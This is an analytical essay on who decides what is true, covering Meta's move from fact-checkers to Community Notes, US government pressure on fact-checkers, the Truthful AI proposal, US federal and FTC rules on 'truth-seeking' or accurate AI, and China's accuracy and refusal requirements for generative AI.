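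Official rulings are easiest to defend when the question is narrow, the evidence is public and the official has nothing to gain, and hardest when the government is judging its critics. But even a narrow question can be disputed, as Minnesota found when it tried to penalise false statements about who may vote.

### Meta's end to US fact-checking

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and adopt Community Notes. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that their biases showed in what they chose to check and how, and that a programme meant to inform people had too often become a tool for censorship.

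Fact-checkers replied in an open letter through the International Fact-Checking Network. They pointed out that they had never removed a post, that Meta alone decided what happened to the posts they rated, and that Meta had required them to meet the network's standards of nonpartisanship. Meta had also exempted politicians' own posts from the programme.

The two sides were partly arguing about different powers. A fact-checker who publishes an article contributes to the debate, but the article has much more power when a platform with billions of users shows a post to fewer people because of it. Meta could have kept the fact-checks without reducing the reach of posts, which would have addressed much of the complaint about censorship but not the one about bias.

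Unequal results alone don't prove bias. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended Trump supporters far more often than Biden supporters. But the Trump supporters had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites. A truth rule can therefore affect one side more without any bias in its enforcement, just as an AI label can if one party uses more AI.

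Meta's US fact-checking programme ended in April 2025. In September Meta reported that contributors had written about 15,000 notes and that it had published 6% of them, or roughly 900. That is about six a day over five months across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A published note carries no penalty, so it doesn't reduce a post's reach as a "False" rating did.

Meta also reported that mistakes in enforcing its rules in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Ending the fact-checking programme can't have caused that fall, because the programme was still running at the time. A more likely cause is other changes that Meta announced in January, such as using less automation for minor violations. None of these figures shows whether Americans now see or believe more false claims on Meta's platforms.

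### Government pressure on fact-checkers

In an order signed on the first day of his second term, Trump accused the previous administration of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, investigated organisations that judge the media. In May 2025 it demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, and from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The FTC was looking into whether such groups had helped advertisers boycott certain publishers and platforms. In August a federal judge blocked the demand to Media Matters as probable retaliation for its journalism. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026.

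In December 2025 the State Department told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking or content moderation, and to refuse those they found complicit in censoring Americans. Later that month it barred five Europeans from the country, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and the head of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites.

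Fact-checkers answer that their work is journalism, that it adds information to a debate, and that the First Amendment protects it. Part of the government's investigation serves a legitimate interest, because a boycott organised by competing advertisers can break competition law. The FTC could establish that a boycott was illegal without deciding whether any rating was fair. But if officials punish an organisation for biased ratings, they have to decide what an unbiased rating would have been, which makes the government an arbiter of truth too.

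### Does Community Notes remove the arbiter?

No one at X or Meta has to approve an individual Community Note. The companies choose the scoring formula, the threshold for display and the rules for joining. They can defend these as general choices made in advance, like those behind a provenance label. But raters still judge whether posts are misleading, so the system spreads the arbiter's role among them instead of removing it.

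When the role is spread out, no minister can phone the raters to pressure them, and neither political camp can get a note displayed on its own. But each large camp has something close to a veto, so a falsehood that one camp favours can stay uncorrected. A small religious minority has no such veto, and if both camps distrust it, they may agree on a note that treats it unfairly. No editor has to give reasons or publish a correction when a note is wrong.

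Raters also rely on institutions for their evidence. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that notes cited fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. If fact-checking organisations close, contributors will have less to cite. X has also taken back some of the work by having its own AI program write many of the notes.

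### Truth standards for AI systems

A chatbot's owner can't avoid influencing what it tells people. Developers choose the training data and reward some answers over others. Some governments and researchers have therefore proposed rules about truth for the AI system itself.

*Truthful AI*, by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), makes the best-known proposal. It distinguishes honesty, stating what one believes, from truthfulness, stating what is true. Laws against lying usually depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which is hard to establish for an AI system. The paper proposes that AI should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. A chatbot would break this rule if it recommended a dangerous combination of medicines despite clear warnings in standard references, but not if it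 repeated a well-supported finding that scientists later overturned.

One kind of institution would test systems before release, and another would examine their statements afterwards. Evans and colleagues also suggest a way to deal with answers that are true but misleading. A user could ask a truthful system, "Would I think your last answer was misleading if I researched this for a long time?" The system would have to answer this truthfully too.

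Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the evaluators and use the standard for censorship and propaganda. A captured evaluator would not need to falsify much. Suppose a certifier asks each model 1,000 questions, 50 of them politically contested, and requires a score of 97%.

| Model | 950 ordinary questions | 50 contested questions | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
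| **A** | All correct | Rejects the certifier's view on all 50 | 95.0% | Fails |
| **B** | 25 wrong | Accepts the certifier's view on all 50 | 97.5% | Passes |

Model A is more accurate on everything that isn't in dispute, but it fails certification. The certifier could drop the contested questions or accept an answer that explains the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide which questions are contested. Publishing the questions and having several independent certifiers would at least make the capture of a certifier easier to notice.

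### "Truth-seeking" AI in US federal purchasing

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order Trump signed in July 2025, requires large language models bought by federal agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to Government Executive (2025), a truth-seeking model must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. These aims are sensible for a government research tool, but the order also lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Neutrality as the order defines it therefore favours one side of a political dispute.

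The order applies only to purchasing. The White House states in it that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A buyer can ordinarily choose the product it wants, and some opponents of the policy accept that the rule may be lawful.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models. Vendors have to tell the agency how their model was built, trained and modified. The guidance doesn't prohibit any particular model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. National security systems run by the Defense Department are exempt, as are models under free open-source licences.

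So a rule about truth became largely a rule about disclosing how the model was made, which is much easier to enforce. But agencies also had to give staff a way to report models that break the principles. If an employee reports an answer about the causes of the Civil War, someone in the agency has to decide whether it was truthful.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) put the guidance into effect for that department in May. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, kept "unbiased AI" requirements in its revised draft terms in August. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations asked it to remove them because they were poorly defined.

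### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

A second order, in December 2025, went beyond purchasing and directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order's main target was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado later repealed and replaced.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC released its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's theory is that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards an ideological goal deceives them. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count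 as deception, but a company must not mislead people about how often they happen. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect.

Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, argues that the legal theory covers statements *about* AI models, not statements *by* them. On this reading, a company may sell a chatbot with any politics it likes, as long as it doesn't claim or imply otherwise. The FTC already judges claims about AI products. Sayyed (2026), who agrees that such products are not exempt from the law, cites Workado, which advertised an AI detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that a test had found it 53% accurate on general text. The FTC could decide that case by counting the detector's errors, without judging what the texts said.

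Accuracy is much harder to test in a chatbot that discusses history and politics. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, argue that no model has an unaltered, neutral state from which to measure distortion. A newly trained model only continues text. To make it useful, developers have to decide what counts as a good answer.

Suppose a developer trains a hiring tool on the records of a company whose managers promoted 30% of its men but only 15% of its women with the same performance (the figures are invented). The tool would rank women lower, and it would predict past promotions accurately. If the developer corrected for the gap, the tool would predict past promotions less well and performance better. Before the FTC could call the correction a distortion, it would have to decide whether accuracy means predicting promotions or predicting performance.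 The State Attorneys General (2026) make a related point in their reply to the FTC, calling efforts to remove unlawful bias "a Feature, not a Bug".

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also compare the proposal to a rule for newspapers. Newspapers promise to report the truth, but few Americans would let a federal agency decide which papers had put ideology ahead of accuracy and make them print a disclaimer. The groups add that a later administration could use the same power against what models tell people about vaccines or climate science. The FTC would probably answer, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is targeting misleading commercial statements and not editorial judgement. That answer is more convincing when a company has made a specific promise than when the FTC infers one from the general idea of a helpful chatbot.

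*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Washington think tank FDD, supports the proposal. It argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer-protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical guidance. A company that secretly altered medical answers to favour a sponsor would be a clear example, and the FTC could prove the arrangement from the company's own records.

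The proposal does less to override state law than the order called for. Moriarty points out that a company could obey both Colorado's original law and the federal ban on deception by disclosing what it had done. The International Center for Law & Economics also knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the federal ban. The FTC took comments until 31 July 2026. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

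### China's accuracy rules

China applies its rules to generative AI services offered to the public, whoever buys them. A draft from April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate. Developers could not have guaranteed that, because language models make unintended mistakes. The final measures, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable. They also require services to uphold "core socialist values", and they prohibit false and harmful information and content that threatens state power.

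A technical document from 2024 shows how evaluators can test this. It lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values, and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

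Evans and colleagues feared that political interests might capture a truth standard. In China, political control is part of the standard from the start, because the state decides which answers are acceptable. Much of that control doesn't require a model to say anything false. Early in 2025, for example, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek found that it declined to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, a refusal that a rule against falsehood would not catch.
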